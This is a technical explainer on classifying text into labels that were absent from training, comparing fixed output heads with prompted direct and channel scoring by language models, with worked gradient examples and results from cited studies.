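# Classifying with labels that were absent from training: prompted classifiers and fixed output heads

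## Why a fixed output layer cannot name a new label

Text classification sorts text into categories, for example to filter spam, route customer messages or flag abusive posts. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are texts already marked with the right category. The list of categories tends to change after training, and whether a classifier can handle the new list depends on how it represents its labels. In the standard design, each label is a position in the last layer of a neural network, and an engineer fixes the number of positions before training. The alternative is to give the model its labels as words. Anyone can then add a label by typing it, though the model may apply it inaccurately.

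Suppose a company trains a classifier on several thousand old support tickets, and it does well at sorting new ones into three categories: billing, delivery and login. Then a privacy law comes into force, and customers start writing in to have their data deleted. The company wants a fourth category, privacy, but the classifier still assigns every one of these tickets to billing, delivery or login.

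Each category is a *label*. Billing, delivery and login are *seen labels* because the task's training data contains labelled examples of them. Privacy is an *unseen label* because the training data contains no labelled examples of it. The *candidate set* is the set of labels the classifier has to choose from at test time, and it has just grown from three to four.

### One row of weights per label

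A classifier of this kind has two parts. The larger part turns the ticket into a vector h, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The smaller part, the *classification head*, turns h into a score for each label. Many text classifiers still follow the pattern of BERT, a network from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT puts a special marker in front of every text and uses the network's final vector at that marker as h. The head is a matrix W with K rows, one for each label, and H columns, where H is the length of h. In the smaller BERT model H is 768, so a head for the three ticket categories holds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Training on the new task adds only these weights, and all the others come from earlier training on unlabelled text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, describes the same arrangement, with a single pass through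 the network from text to probabilities.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, write the head in one line:

p = softmax(Wh)

The product Wh is easiest to follow row by row. Each label j has one row, w_j. Multiplying that row by h, number by number, and adding up the products gives a single raw score, the label's *logit*:

z_j = w_j · h

*Softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

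p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If a deletion request produces logits of 1.2 for billing, 0.3 for delivery and −0.4 for login, the exponentials are 3.32, 1.35 and 0.67, which add up to 5.34. The probabilities are then 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13, so the ticket goes to billing.

The classifier computes no score for privacy, which is different from giving it a low score or a probability of zero. The score would be w_privacy · h, but W has no row w_privacy. Softmax also leaves no probability for labels outside the list, because the three probabilities sum to one for every ticket. The vector h may contain everything needed to recognise a deletion request, and a better encoder might make that information clearer, but without that row the head cannot use it to score privacy. The shape of W explains why Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, report exactly 0% accuracy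 for a fixed-head classifier on a new set of intents.

The company could treat a low top probability as a sign that none of the labels fits. That may catch some deletion requests, but it can only reject them. If the company adds two categories, say privacy and accessibility, a low top probability won't show which one a ticket belongs to. The company could instead append a fourth row to W, which would give privacy a logit. But if the numbers in that row are random, the score will be too, and useful numbers normally have to be learned from labelled privacy tickets, which the company does not yet have.

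A new employee could sort tickets into "privacy" without examples, because the word makes it fairly clear which tickets belong there. The fixed head has no access to the word. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* that conventional classifiers store their labels as index numbers, such as 0 for billing, 1 for delivery and 2 for login. If someone renamed billing to "giraffe" throughout the training file, index 0 would still stand for the same tickets, and training from the same random starting point would produce the same weights. Because the names of the seen labels don't influence W, it contains no relation between names and rows that could be used to work out a row for a new name. Yin and colleagues argue that a classifier for new labels has to represent what the labels mean. They trace the idea to work from 2008 on "dataless classification",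 which places texts and label names in a common space and picks the label closest to the text.

### A row that exists and still loses

A *language model* offers one way to use the label's name. It is a network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict a missing or following *token* (a word or piece of a word). It too ends in a matrix and a softmax. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, write this last step as softmax(Oh). The formula is the same as before, but the matrix O has one row for every token in the vocabulary, or 262,144 rows in Google's Gemma 3 models. The model has already learned the row or rows for "privacy" from ordinary text.

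Classifying with such a model requires a *prompt*, the text that goes into the model, and a *verbalizer*, the rule that turns each label into words. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) formally defines both for models that fill gaps. A pattern rewrites the input as text with exactly one gap, and the verbalizer maps each label to its own word in the model's vocabulary. The predicted label is the one whose word is most likely to fill the gap. Min and colleagues allow whole phrases, such as "It was great" for a positive film review and "It was terrible" for a negative one. For the tickets, the prompt might be the customer's message followed by "This message is about", and the verbalizer could use the four labels unchanged. Adding the label "privacy" then takes one word, and the model can score it immediately. Using a model this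 way without any labelled examples of the task is called *zero-shot* classification.

So the row for "privacy" is no longer missing. Problems can still arise if the company then tries to improve accuracy by training the model on its old tickets, none of which has "privacy" as the right answer. They arise because of how training changes a single logit.

Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. Substituting the formula for softmax splits it into two terms:

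L = −log p_y = log(Σ_k exp(z_k)) − z_y

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of any label j. The first term gives exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j again. The second gives −1 if j is the correct label and nothing otherwise. Writing 1[j=y] for a quantity that is 1 when j equals y and 0 when it does not, the gradient is

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − 1[j=y]

*Adaptive Sparse Softmax* (Lv, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for each logit as p_j − 1 for the correct label and p_j for every other label. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The correct label's gradient is negative, so its logit rises. Every other label's gradient is positive, because softmax never produces an exact zero, so its logit falls. Training therefore raises a seen label's logit on that label's own examples and lowers it on other labels' examples, but it only lowers the logit of a label that is never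 correct.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Three labels, A, B and C, start with equal logits, and the training texts split evenly between A and B. C is a legitimate candidate, but no training text belongs to it. For simplicity, the three logits are the same for every text and are the only thing training can change. Training then takes one step of size 1 against the average gradient.

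| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gradient from a text of class A | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gradient from a text of class B | 0.333 | −0.667 | 0.333 |
| Average gradient | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 |
| Logit after the step | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Probability after the step | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.233 |

One training step takes C's probability from 0.333 to about 0.233. The texts of class A push B down as hard as they push C, but B's own texts more than make up for it, and C has no texts of its own. Ten such steps bring C to about 0.058. The fall slows because the push on C equals its probability, but the push is always downward. Lv and colleagues note that softmax can never give the correct label a probability of exactly 1, so raising that probability still reduces the loss even after the classifier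 gets every training text right.

### From logits to rows

In a real model the logits are not free-standing numbers. They come from rows and vectors, and the chain rule carries the gradient back to the row:

∂L/∂w_j = (p_j − 1[j=y]) h

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives how training updates the output matrix of a language model. The row of the correct token moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to its token's current probability.

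Whether this lowers the privacy logit on a future deletion request depends on how similar that request is to the old tickets. If an old ticket has the vector h and the new request has h′, a training step of size η on the old ticket changes the privacy logit on the new request by −η p_privacy (h · h′). The logit falls when the two vectors point in roughly the same direction, as one might expect of two messages to the same help desk, and does not change when they are at right angles. Considering only the update to the privacy row, the logit is therefore certain to fall on the training texts but only likely to fall on others.

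Freezing the matrix does not remove the pressure, because training can still change h. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is Σ_j p_j w_j − w_y, so training moves h towards the row of the correct label and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows, including privacy's.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, tested what happens to output-layer rows for tokens that never appear in training. They trained small language models, with 10 layers and 60 to 75 million parameters, on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B". They kept 100 tokens of the vocabulary out of the training data, then used them as names in new puzzles. The standard model handled familiar names well but failed when its reasoning had to include a held-out one. It either ignored the token or wrote a familiar name in its place. The model had learned not to produce the held-out tokens,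 even though its output layer had a row for each of them.

The same paper proves that the rows of absent labels also tend to merge. For two labels i and j that never occur in the data, one training step changes the distance between their rows by a factor of at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

Here λ is the strength of weight decay (which steadily pulls all weights towards zero), η is the step size, r is an upper limit on the length of h, and p is the highest probability that the model still gives either label on any training text. Once p falls below λ/r² during training, the factor is smaller than one and the rows move closer together. The labels "privacy" and "accessibility" could then both be hard to predict and hard to tell apart. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse with AdamW, an optimiser commonly used for language models.

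The vectors of unused tokens also partly align in larger models. Gemma 3 has 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how closely their vectors align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. (Gemma uses one matrix for both input and output, so these vectors are also the output rows.) The average was 0.78 for unused tokens and 0.09 for ordinary ones in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 0.24 and 0.01 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the smallest model on logic puzzles took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as names, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses the shared direction to detect tokens that a model has barely trained on, and explains that this direction lets the model reliably give them "highly negative logits".

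Unused tokens are an extreme case, though. A word like "privacy" already has a meaningful row before the company's training run begins, and a few thousand tickets add little training compared with the training that shaped that row.

### Suppressed or forgotten

The closest match to that situation comes from image classification. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from classifiers that could already recognise every class in the test. They trained them further on some of the classes in a new visual style, keeping a row in the output layer for every class, then tested them on all of the classes. On Office-Home, a set of 65 kinds of object in four styles, they trained on 30 classes, and accuracy on the remaining 35 fell from 65.5% to 22.4%. On two variants of ImageNet, one of sketches and one of paintings, cartoons and similar renderings, they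 trained on half the classes, and accuracy on the other half fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

To locate the problem, Mai and colleagues then split the probability of an absent class into two factors: the probability that the image belongs to any of the absent classes, and the probability of the particular class given that it does. The second factor was not the problem, since the classifier's accuracy when choosing among only the absent classes improved in the first few rounds of training and then stayed level. The vectors had improved too. Nearly all the damage was in the first factor, because the logits of the trained classes had consistently risen above those of the absent ones.

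The gradient explains much of this. No training image pushes the logit of an absent class up, so the class's row can only move against the vectors of the training images, and all the absent rows move in much the same direction. Mai and colleagues measured these updates and found them nearly uniform. A uniform shift preserves the order among the absent classes, and adding the same constant to all their logits undoes it. To choose the constant without examples of the absent classes, they treated some of the trained classes as absent and looked for the value that balanced the two groups. On Office-Home, this brought accuracy on the absent classes back to 63.1%, while accuracy on the trained classes fell from 88.3% to 82.3%. On the ImageNet variants, accuracy on the absent classes reached 54.0%, well above where it had started, but accuracy on the trained classes fell from 81.3% to 60.1%. A more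 cautious constant, estimated from the average gap between the logits, lowered accuracy on the trained classes by about a point or less, but brought the absent classes to only 44.9% on Office-Home and 30.5% on the ImageNet variants.

They also tried freezing the head, which should protect the absent rows, but this made the vectors worse, as expected from the gradient on h. When images were classified by the nearest class-average vector, without using the head, accuracy on the absent classes of the ImageNet variants was 36.3% after training with a frozen head and 50.5% after ordinary training.

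This is encouraging for anyone repairing a classifier, because a suppressed label is much easier to bring back than a forgotten one. The finding may not fully carry over to language models, though. Mai and colleagues got good results with plain gradient descent, but saw noticeable degradation with Adam and other adaptive optimisers unless they kept the learning rate small. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk explain that Adam enlarges the updates to the rows of rare tokens relative to those of frequent ones, and the output word for an absent label is about as rare as a token can be.

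A test's design determines how much of this it can show. Yin and colleagues distinguish two designs. In a *partially unseen test*, the classifier trains on some of the labels, then chooses among all of them. In a *fully unseen test*, it gets no labelled examples for any candidate. A fully unseen test shows whether a model can use a label's name, but not whether other labels' examples suppress a new label, because there are no such examples. The partially unseen test resembles the company's position, and Min and colleagues found language models that stopped predicting a label once its examples were missing from the training set.

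Putting labels into words supplies the missing row, but it does not necessarily protect a new label from training on its competitors. The gradient argument applies wherever softmax scores the label's words as output, though not in the same form when the words are part of the input, because they then have no logit for the other labels' examples to push down.

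## Scoring label names with a language model

A language model gives a probability to any string of words, so it can rank the names of labels before anyone has labelled a ticket. *Direct scoring* ranks the labels by the probability of each label's words given the text. It takes five steps:

1. Write the verbalizer, which for the tickets can be the four label names unchanged.
2. Build the prompt by putting the ticket into a fixed template.
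3. Compute the probability of each label's words after the prompt. If a label has several tokens, multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first, and so on.
4. Normalise for length, so that a label does not lose simply because it has more tokens.
5. Pick the label with the highest score.

Adding a label changes only the first step. If "data deletion" works better than "privacy" as a label name, the company only has to edit the string.

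Steps 3 and 4 take some care because real labels are often several tokens long. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports an average of 3.5 tokens per label in Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions with 77 labels. Earlier methods often scored only the first token, so they could not distinguish "very positive" from "very negative".

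Multiplying the token probabilities favours short labels, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. The usual remedy is to take the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, but this can favour long labels instead. Suppose "billing" is one token with a probability of 0.05, and "returns and refunds" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.03, 0.90 and 0.95. The products are 0.05 and 0.026, so "billing" scores higher. After normalisation the scores are 0.05 and 0.29, so the longer label scores much higher. Its last two tokens are nearly certain given the first, so they add almost no information about the ticket, yet they raise the average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found both errors when they used Llama 3.1 to sort questions by topic. Without normalisation it chose "Health" and "Sports" too often, and with normalisation it chose "Business & Finance"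 too often.

### Correcting for labels the model already favours

A language model assigns some label names a higher probability than others even before a ticket is added to the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, a dataset with equal numbers of texts for each of its 14 topics. In general, GPT-3 tended to over-predict labels whose names are common on the web.

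*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another source of bias. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including synonyms that are not among the candidates. If the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, "whirlpool bath" may be the only sensible option on the list, but "bathtub" takes much of the probability. Similarly, "privacy" shares its probability with "data protection" and "deleting my account".

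Both papers divide each label's probability by the probability it gets when there is no text to classify:

score(y) = P(y | text) / P(y | empty input)

Zhao and colleagues put a placeholder such as "N/A" where the text would go. Holtzman and colleagues keep only a short piece of the prompt, usually its ending. Either way, the ratio measures how much more likely the text makes the label. Here is an invented example for a customer who wants their data erased:

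| Label | Probability after the ticket | Probability after an empty input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| privacy | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4 |
| billing | 0.030 | 0.015 | 2 |

Billing has the highest uncorrected score, but privacy has the highest ratio, because the ticket makes the word "privacy" four times as likely and "billing" only twice as likely. The correction suits new labels well because the denominator needs no labelled examples. The company can compute the denominator once for each label and reuse it for every ticket.

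Zhao and colleagues' correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with no examples in the prompt, from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, which has four news topics, and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. With the same model and their own template, Holtzman and colleagues reached 75.4% on AG News without correction, and dividing the scores lowered this to 74.7%. Much of Zhao and colleagues' gain on AG News therefore seems to come from undoing a bias that their prompt had introduced.

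Holtzman and colleagues' version gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% of 16 test sets with the largest GPT-3 model and on 87% with the smallest they tried. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the natural ending of a passage, it scored only 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for length normalisation alone. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd even without the passage, and dividing by an ending's own probability removes that clue.

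The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one AG News test by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was 48.5% without the correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the empty input and 65.5% with a string of gibberish. Averaging over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string gave 66.5%. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) lists two later variants, which replace the empty input with random text from the same domain or with the average over a batch of real inputs. A batch of old tickets would be easy to find, but if few of them concern privacy, the average is little guide to how the model treats that label when it fits.

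The order of the operations is critical for long labels. If a text doubles the probability of every token in a label, the ratio is 2 for a one-token label and 16 for a four-token label. Normalising first makes both ratios 2. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared the options using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with five labelled examples in each prompt. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed and false predictions for each label and weights all labels equally.

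| Scoring rule | AG News (4 labels) | Banking77 (77 labels) | CLINC150 (150 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 83.8 | 37.8 | 55.9 |
| Normalised for length | 85.3 | 36.3 | 64.1 |
| Divided by the empty-input score only | 84.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Normalised, then divided | 78.0 | 59.5 | 73.1 |

Dividing without normalising made the classifier useless on the larger sets. Doing both steps in the right order greatly improved results on those sets but lowered the score by several points on AG News, where the five examples already covered all four labels.

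Other studies found much smaller differences between scoring rules. *Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024) tested 72 models on 15 datasets and found that the scoring rule had no significant effect. This test pooled the datasets, however, so gains on some could have cancelled losses on others. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tried several length rules on 11 open models, with up to 151 labels, and found that the choice rarely changed accuracy significantly. It did not test the empty-input correction.

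The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Cook and Song listed the permitted labels in the prompt, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not. A model with the list in its prompt should give less probability to unlisted synonyms, which leaves less for a correction to fix. The correction therefore looks most useful when the prompt does not show the labels, and it is worth testing on a few dozen tickets first.

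### Output formats and their costs

Direct scoring needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. It also takes more programming than asking the model to write the answer. There are several ways to ask, and their costs grow at different rates as the company adds labels.

| Format | Output for each text | What grows with the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
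| Direct scoring | A score for every label | The label tokens to score |
| Free generation | Any text, ideally a label | The list in the prompt |
| Restricted generation | One label from the candidate set | The list in the prompt, if there is one, and the set of permitted continuations |
| Multiple choice | One letter or other short code | The list in the prompt |
| Yes/no questions | One yes or no per label | The number of questions |

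In *free generation*, the prompt lists the labels and asks for one of them, and a program looks for the answer in the model's text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models this way on identifying the intent of a short request, such as setting an alarm. The models had between 135 million and 9 billion parameters, small enough for many companies to run themselves. Each model could write at most 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the label after the program standardized details such as capitals and punctuation.

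Average accuracy was 80.7% on SNIPS (7 labels), 43.2% on MASSIVE (60 labels) and 34.8% on MTOP (117 labels). But accuracy did not depend only on the number of labels. The models averaged 46.8% on the 150 labels of CLINC150 and 29.9% on the 53 labels of Powerplay11, a set of real messages to a fantasy cricket service. The best model reached 53.7% on Powerplay11.

Model size did not determine the score either. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had the best overall score, 0.660, and took 48.5 milliseconds per message. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.632 in 20.8 milliseconds, ahead of every 7-billion-parameter model that had not been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). The smaller model seems a better starting point for a company with a modest budget.

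Free generation can also produce answers that are not on the list. Ganesh and colleagues counted these as wrong but did not report how many there were. They probably made up most of the answers from SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which averaged 0.8% over SNIPS, Banking77 and CLINC150. With that average, it scored at most 2.4% on SNIPS, where guessing among the seven labels would give about 14%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored zero on MASSIVE because it used all 20 of its tokens on reasoning before it reached an answer.

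*Restricted generation* prevents invalid labels by blocking, at each step, every token that cannot continue a label on the list. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) notes that the method then fails only if the model runs out of tokens before answering or the text exceeds the model's input limit.

Restricting the output to listed labels can itself cause the model to choose the wrong one. Suppose the list contains "account closure" and "privacy". After a deletion request, the model gives "account" a probability of 0.5 and "privacy" 0.3. The most likely word after "account" is "deletion", but "account deletion" is not on the list, and "closure" has a probability of only 0.1. A program that takes the most likely permitted token at each step will choose "account" and then have to add "closure", even though "account closure" as a whole has a probability of 0.05, far below that of "privacy".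 *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this bias and proposes a sampling method to correct it.

The effect may be small in practice. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) compared free and restricted generation for labelling political and other texts. Restriction changed some answers that were already valid. Across 48 comparisons between prompts, it never reversed a significant difference, but six comparisons gained or lost significance.

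Scoring every token of each label avoids this mistake but takes more computation. Cook and Song reduce the computation with a prefix tree, in which labels that begin with the same tokens share a branch. They score only the tokens where branches divide, which cut the number of generation steps by 96% on Banking77 and 92% on CLINC150, although the time saved will differ. In the example above, this method would skip "closure" because no other label begins with "account", so it would make the same mistake. In their tests, however, it performed about as well as scoring every token, perhaps because the prompts listed the labels.

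*Multiple choice* gives each label a letter or another short code, so the model produces only one token. Cook and Song found that this lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average compared with the full labels.

The last format asks a separate *yes/no question* for each label, which suits texts that can have several labels at once. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used it in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* to detect 24 emotions and other qualities in Polish texts. With *prefix caching*, a model stores its work on the part of the prompt that all the questions share and reuses it for each one. If a ticket has 300 tokens and each question has 15, the model processes 47,250 tokens for 150 labels without caching and 2,550 with it. The label has to come after the ticket, because otherwise the model must process the ticket again for every question.

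Without fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached a macro-F1 of 0.363 with yes/no questions and 0.250 with one structured answer covering all the labels. The difference disappeared after fine-tuning on the other labels. Yes/no questions were also faster on short texts, but the gap narrowed as texts grew longer, possibly because the cache filled up. They also suit a changing label set, because adding a question leaves the old prompts unchanged, while adding to a label list can change the answers to unrelated tickets. But if each ticket needs exactly one label, the company must decide what to do when a ticket gets two yeses or none.

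The formats also differ in how well they show which answers to trust. Cook and Song measured how often a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based on label probabilities scored 0.74 to 0.77, while asking the model to state its confidence, or sampling several answers and counting how often they agreed, scored 0.57 to 0.66. If the company wants to send doubtful tickets to a person, this is a good reason to use label probabilities even where they do not improve accuracy.

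### Wording, order and arbitrary codes

Accuracy depends on the verbalizer, the words chosen to represent the labels. Min and colleagues tested four verbalizers for each task with GPT-2 Large and no examples. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, direct scoring averaged 63.0%, but the worst verbalizer gave 51.1%, barely better than guessing. The empty-input correction raised the average to 80.3% and the worst result to 76.9%. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they need, the correction lowered the average from 38.7% to 27.7% and the worst result from 26.0% to 12.6%.

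The wording of the rest of the prompt also affects accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues ran the largest GPT-3 on SST-2 with 15 templates. Average accuracy was 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. The correction changed these only to 74.8% and 14.0 points, so trying several wordings is still necessary.

No correction can supply a distinction that the label names leave out. MASSIVE has one label for requests to play music and another for questions about music. Confusing the first with the second was the most common error for 21 of the 41 models that Ganesh and colleagues tested. Since the models came from many families, the label names are a more likely cause than any one model's training. "Privacy" and "login" could be confused in the same way, for instance when a customer reports that a stranger has opened their account. A short definition of each label in the prompt may help.

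Typos in customers' requests also cause errors. Ganesh and colleagues added random typos to the MASSIVE requests, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by 11.7 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had been the most accurate model on clean text. They used only one random set of typos, so the exact gap is uncertain.

When the prompt lists the labels, their order can change the answer. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) studied labels with a natural order, such as ratings, and found position effects in six models that were distinguishable from run-to-run variation. *LELA* (2026) tested how the order of candidates affects a model deciding which entry in a knowledge base a name refers to. Smaller models were more sensitive to the order, but moving the "None" option made little difference.

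*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting models to reason, by adding "Let's think step by step", made almost all of them less biased towards particular positions in multiple-choice tests. A ticket classifier that reasons this way has to generate many more tokens per message. A first check that takes less computation is to reverse the list of labels and count how many predictions change.

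Arbitrary codes are riskier after fine-tuning. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenCLS++*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to identify the purpose of edits to a text, using either label names or numbers assigned to the labels. Accuracy was 82.7% for the name-trained model and 83.2% for the number-trained model when each was tested in its own format. But when the prompt asked the number-trained model for names, its accuracy fell to 10.7%, although every answer was in a valid format. The same model had scored 55.0% before fine-tuning. When asked for numbers, the name-trained model never produced a valid one.

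Changing the scoring method after training also lowered accuracy. When He and colleagues used the name-trained model to pick the label with the highest length-normalised probability, accuracy was 63.6%, about 19 points lower than when the model wrote its answer. A company that fine-tunes its classifier should therefore choose the output format before training and test the trained model in that format.

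## Scoring the text under each label

Direct scoring measures how likely each label's words are to follow the ticket, while *channel scoring* measures how likely the ticket is to follow each label's words. Min and colleagues give the example of a film review, "A three-hour cinema master class". A direct model compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review. A channel model compares the probabilities of the review after each of those phrases. The term "channel" comes from communication theory, where a receiver works out the original message (here, the label) from the noisy signal that leaves a channel (here, the ticket).

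### From Bayes' rule to a score

Bayes' rule connects the two directions. For a text x and a label c,

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

P(c) is the label's *prior*, its probability before anyone has read the text. P(x) is the overall probability of the text. It is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect their order, which leaves

P(c | x) ∝ P(x | c) P(c)

If the K candidates are equally likely beforehand, each has a prior of 1/K. The prior then drops out too, and the classifier picks the label with the highest P(x | c). A language model computes this one word at a time:

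P(x | c) = P(x_1 | c) × P(x_2 | c, x_1) × … × P(x_T | c, x_1, …, x_{T−1})

In practice, programs add the logarithms of these probabilities, because the product for a long text is too small for a computer to store accurately.

Suppose a customer writes only "erase my data", and the company starts with two labels, login and billing. The table gives invented log-probabilities for each word, then the label probabilities before and after the company adds a privacy label.

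| Label | "erase" | "my" | "data" | Total | Probability, two labels | Probability, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| login | −4.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −6.5 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| billing | −4.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −6.9 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| privacy | −4.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −6.1 | – | 0.47 |

To add the label "privacy", the company runs the model once more on the same three words, with "privacy" in front. It doesn't retrain anything, and the scores for login and billing don't change. None of the scores needs correcting for label length, because they all cover the same three words.

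Channel scoring is closely related to the empty-input correction for direct scoring. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(c) gives

P(c | x) / P(c) = P(x | c) / P(x)

The left side is the corrected direct score, and the right side ranks the labels exactly as P(x | c) does. Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) point out this equivalence in *GEN-Z*. The two methods can still give different answers because a language model's probabilities are not consistent in both directions.

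### What training does to an absent label

In direct scoring, the label probabilities sum to one, so a training example that raises the probability of "billing" lowers the probability of the other labels. In channel scoring, the sum is over the words that could come next in the ticket. The gradient has the same form as before, p_v − 1[v = x_t], but v is now one of those words. Training on a billing ticket that starts with "refund" makes "refund" more likely after the label "billing" and the other first words less likely. The label "privacy" has no logit in this calculation. P(x | billing) and P(x | privacy) belong to separate distributions, so one can rise without the other falling.

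When a model scores the text under each label, training does not directly push down the probability of an absent label. Min and colleagues found that such a model, called a channel model, could still predict a label missing from its training data. But the labels usually share the same network weights, so training can still affect a new label. Training on old tickets could make typical help-desk language more likely after every label, which would do little harm. It could also make the model better at predicting tickets only after the labels used in training, which would put a new label at a disadvantage.

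### Generating text from a label's meaning

An early neural test suggests that this disadvantage can be severe. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) built a channel classifier from an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time. The network predicted each word from a vector for the label and a summary of the preceding words. For unseen labels, they took the vectors from GloVe, a collection of word vectors learned from ordinary text. The vector for "politics" is near those of related words, so the network might be able to predict the words in a document about politics without having been trained on any document with that label.

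In one experiment, the researchers removed all the labelled documents of one class, trained a model on the rest and tested it on every class. For comparison, they trained a discriminative LSTM, which predicts the label from the text, with its output rows fixed to the same GloVe vectors. Even with these fixed rows, it never predicted the class left out of training.

The channel model was usually right when it predicted the hidden class, but its *recall* (the share of the class's documents that it found) was only about 1%. Yogatama and colleagues then added a self-training step. They took the development documents that the model had assigned to the hidden class, added them to the training data under that label, and trained the model again. Their main results come from after this step, when the hidden class already had some training texts.

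With self-training, recall on the four AG News topics ranged from 54.3% to 83.3%. On DBPedia it was 90.1% for athletes but zero for office holders, and on Yahoo's question topics it was below 18% for nine of the ten classes. When two AG News classes were hidden at once, recall for one of them was below 7% in all six pairs. A company that adds privacy and accessibility labels at the same time might therefore get one useful label and one that the classifier almost never assigns.

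Yogatama and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminative model could also learn from self-training examples. But it never predicts the hidden class, so it has no examples of that class to start from.

The channel model can also help detect new topics. Summing P(x | c) P(c) over the known labels gives an estimate of P(x), which tended to be lower for documents from a hidden AG News class than for documents from the other classes. A run of tickets with unusually low estimates could be a sign that the company's label list is out of date.

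### Adding a label with a few examples

Channel models look much stronger once a new label has some examples. Yogatama and colleagues also introduced the classes one at a time, without retraining the model on earlier ones. The discriminative LSTM learned to predict whichever class came last and finished with 8.3% accuracy on DBPedia, while a channel model reached 95.7%. They had first trained the channel model's shared parts on unlabelled text and frozen them, so each new class required only two new vectors.

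In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) identify a text's language by estimating how often each token occurs in each language, then choosing the language under which the text is most probable. Each language's estimates come only from its own samples, so adding a language doesn't change the estimates for the others. With five samples for each of 235 languages, the method reached 69% accuracy, compared with 10.5% for fastText, a widely used discriminative classifier.

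Their error analysis shows that a new label, if poorly estimated, can take too many texts as well as too few. Languages with little training data had vague estimates that gave moderate probability to texts in many other languages. These languages and four larger ones with similarly diffuse estimates made up only 3.8% of the test lines but attracted 32.5% of the false positives. This happened partly because each language had a different minimum probability for tokens absent from its own samples. Meister and colleagues capped this minimum at one shared value and rechecked close calls that went to the affected languages. On held-out data, these changes raised macro-F1 from 0.916 to 0.949, above fastText's 0.933.

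### Using descriptions instead of examples

Large pretrained models can start without any samples because they have already learned how topics and words go together. In Min and colleagues' zero-shot tests of GPT-2 Large, average accuracy over all 11 datasets was 43.5% for direct scoring, 50.5% with the empty-input correction and 52.0% for channel scoring. The gap was wider with the worst verbalizer on each dataset, where the averages were 34.9%, 43.6% and 47.0%.

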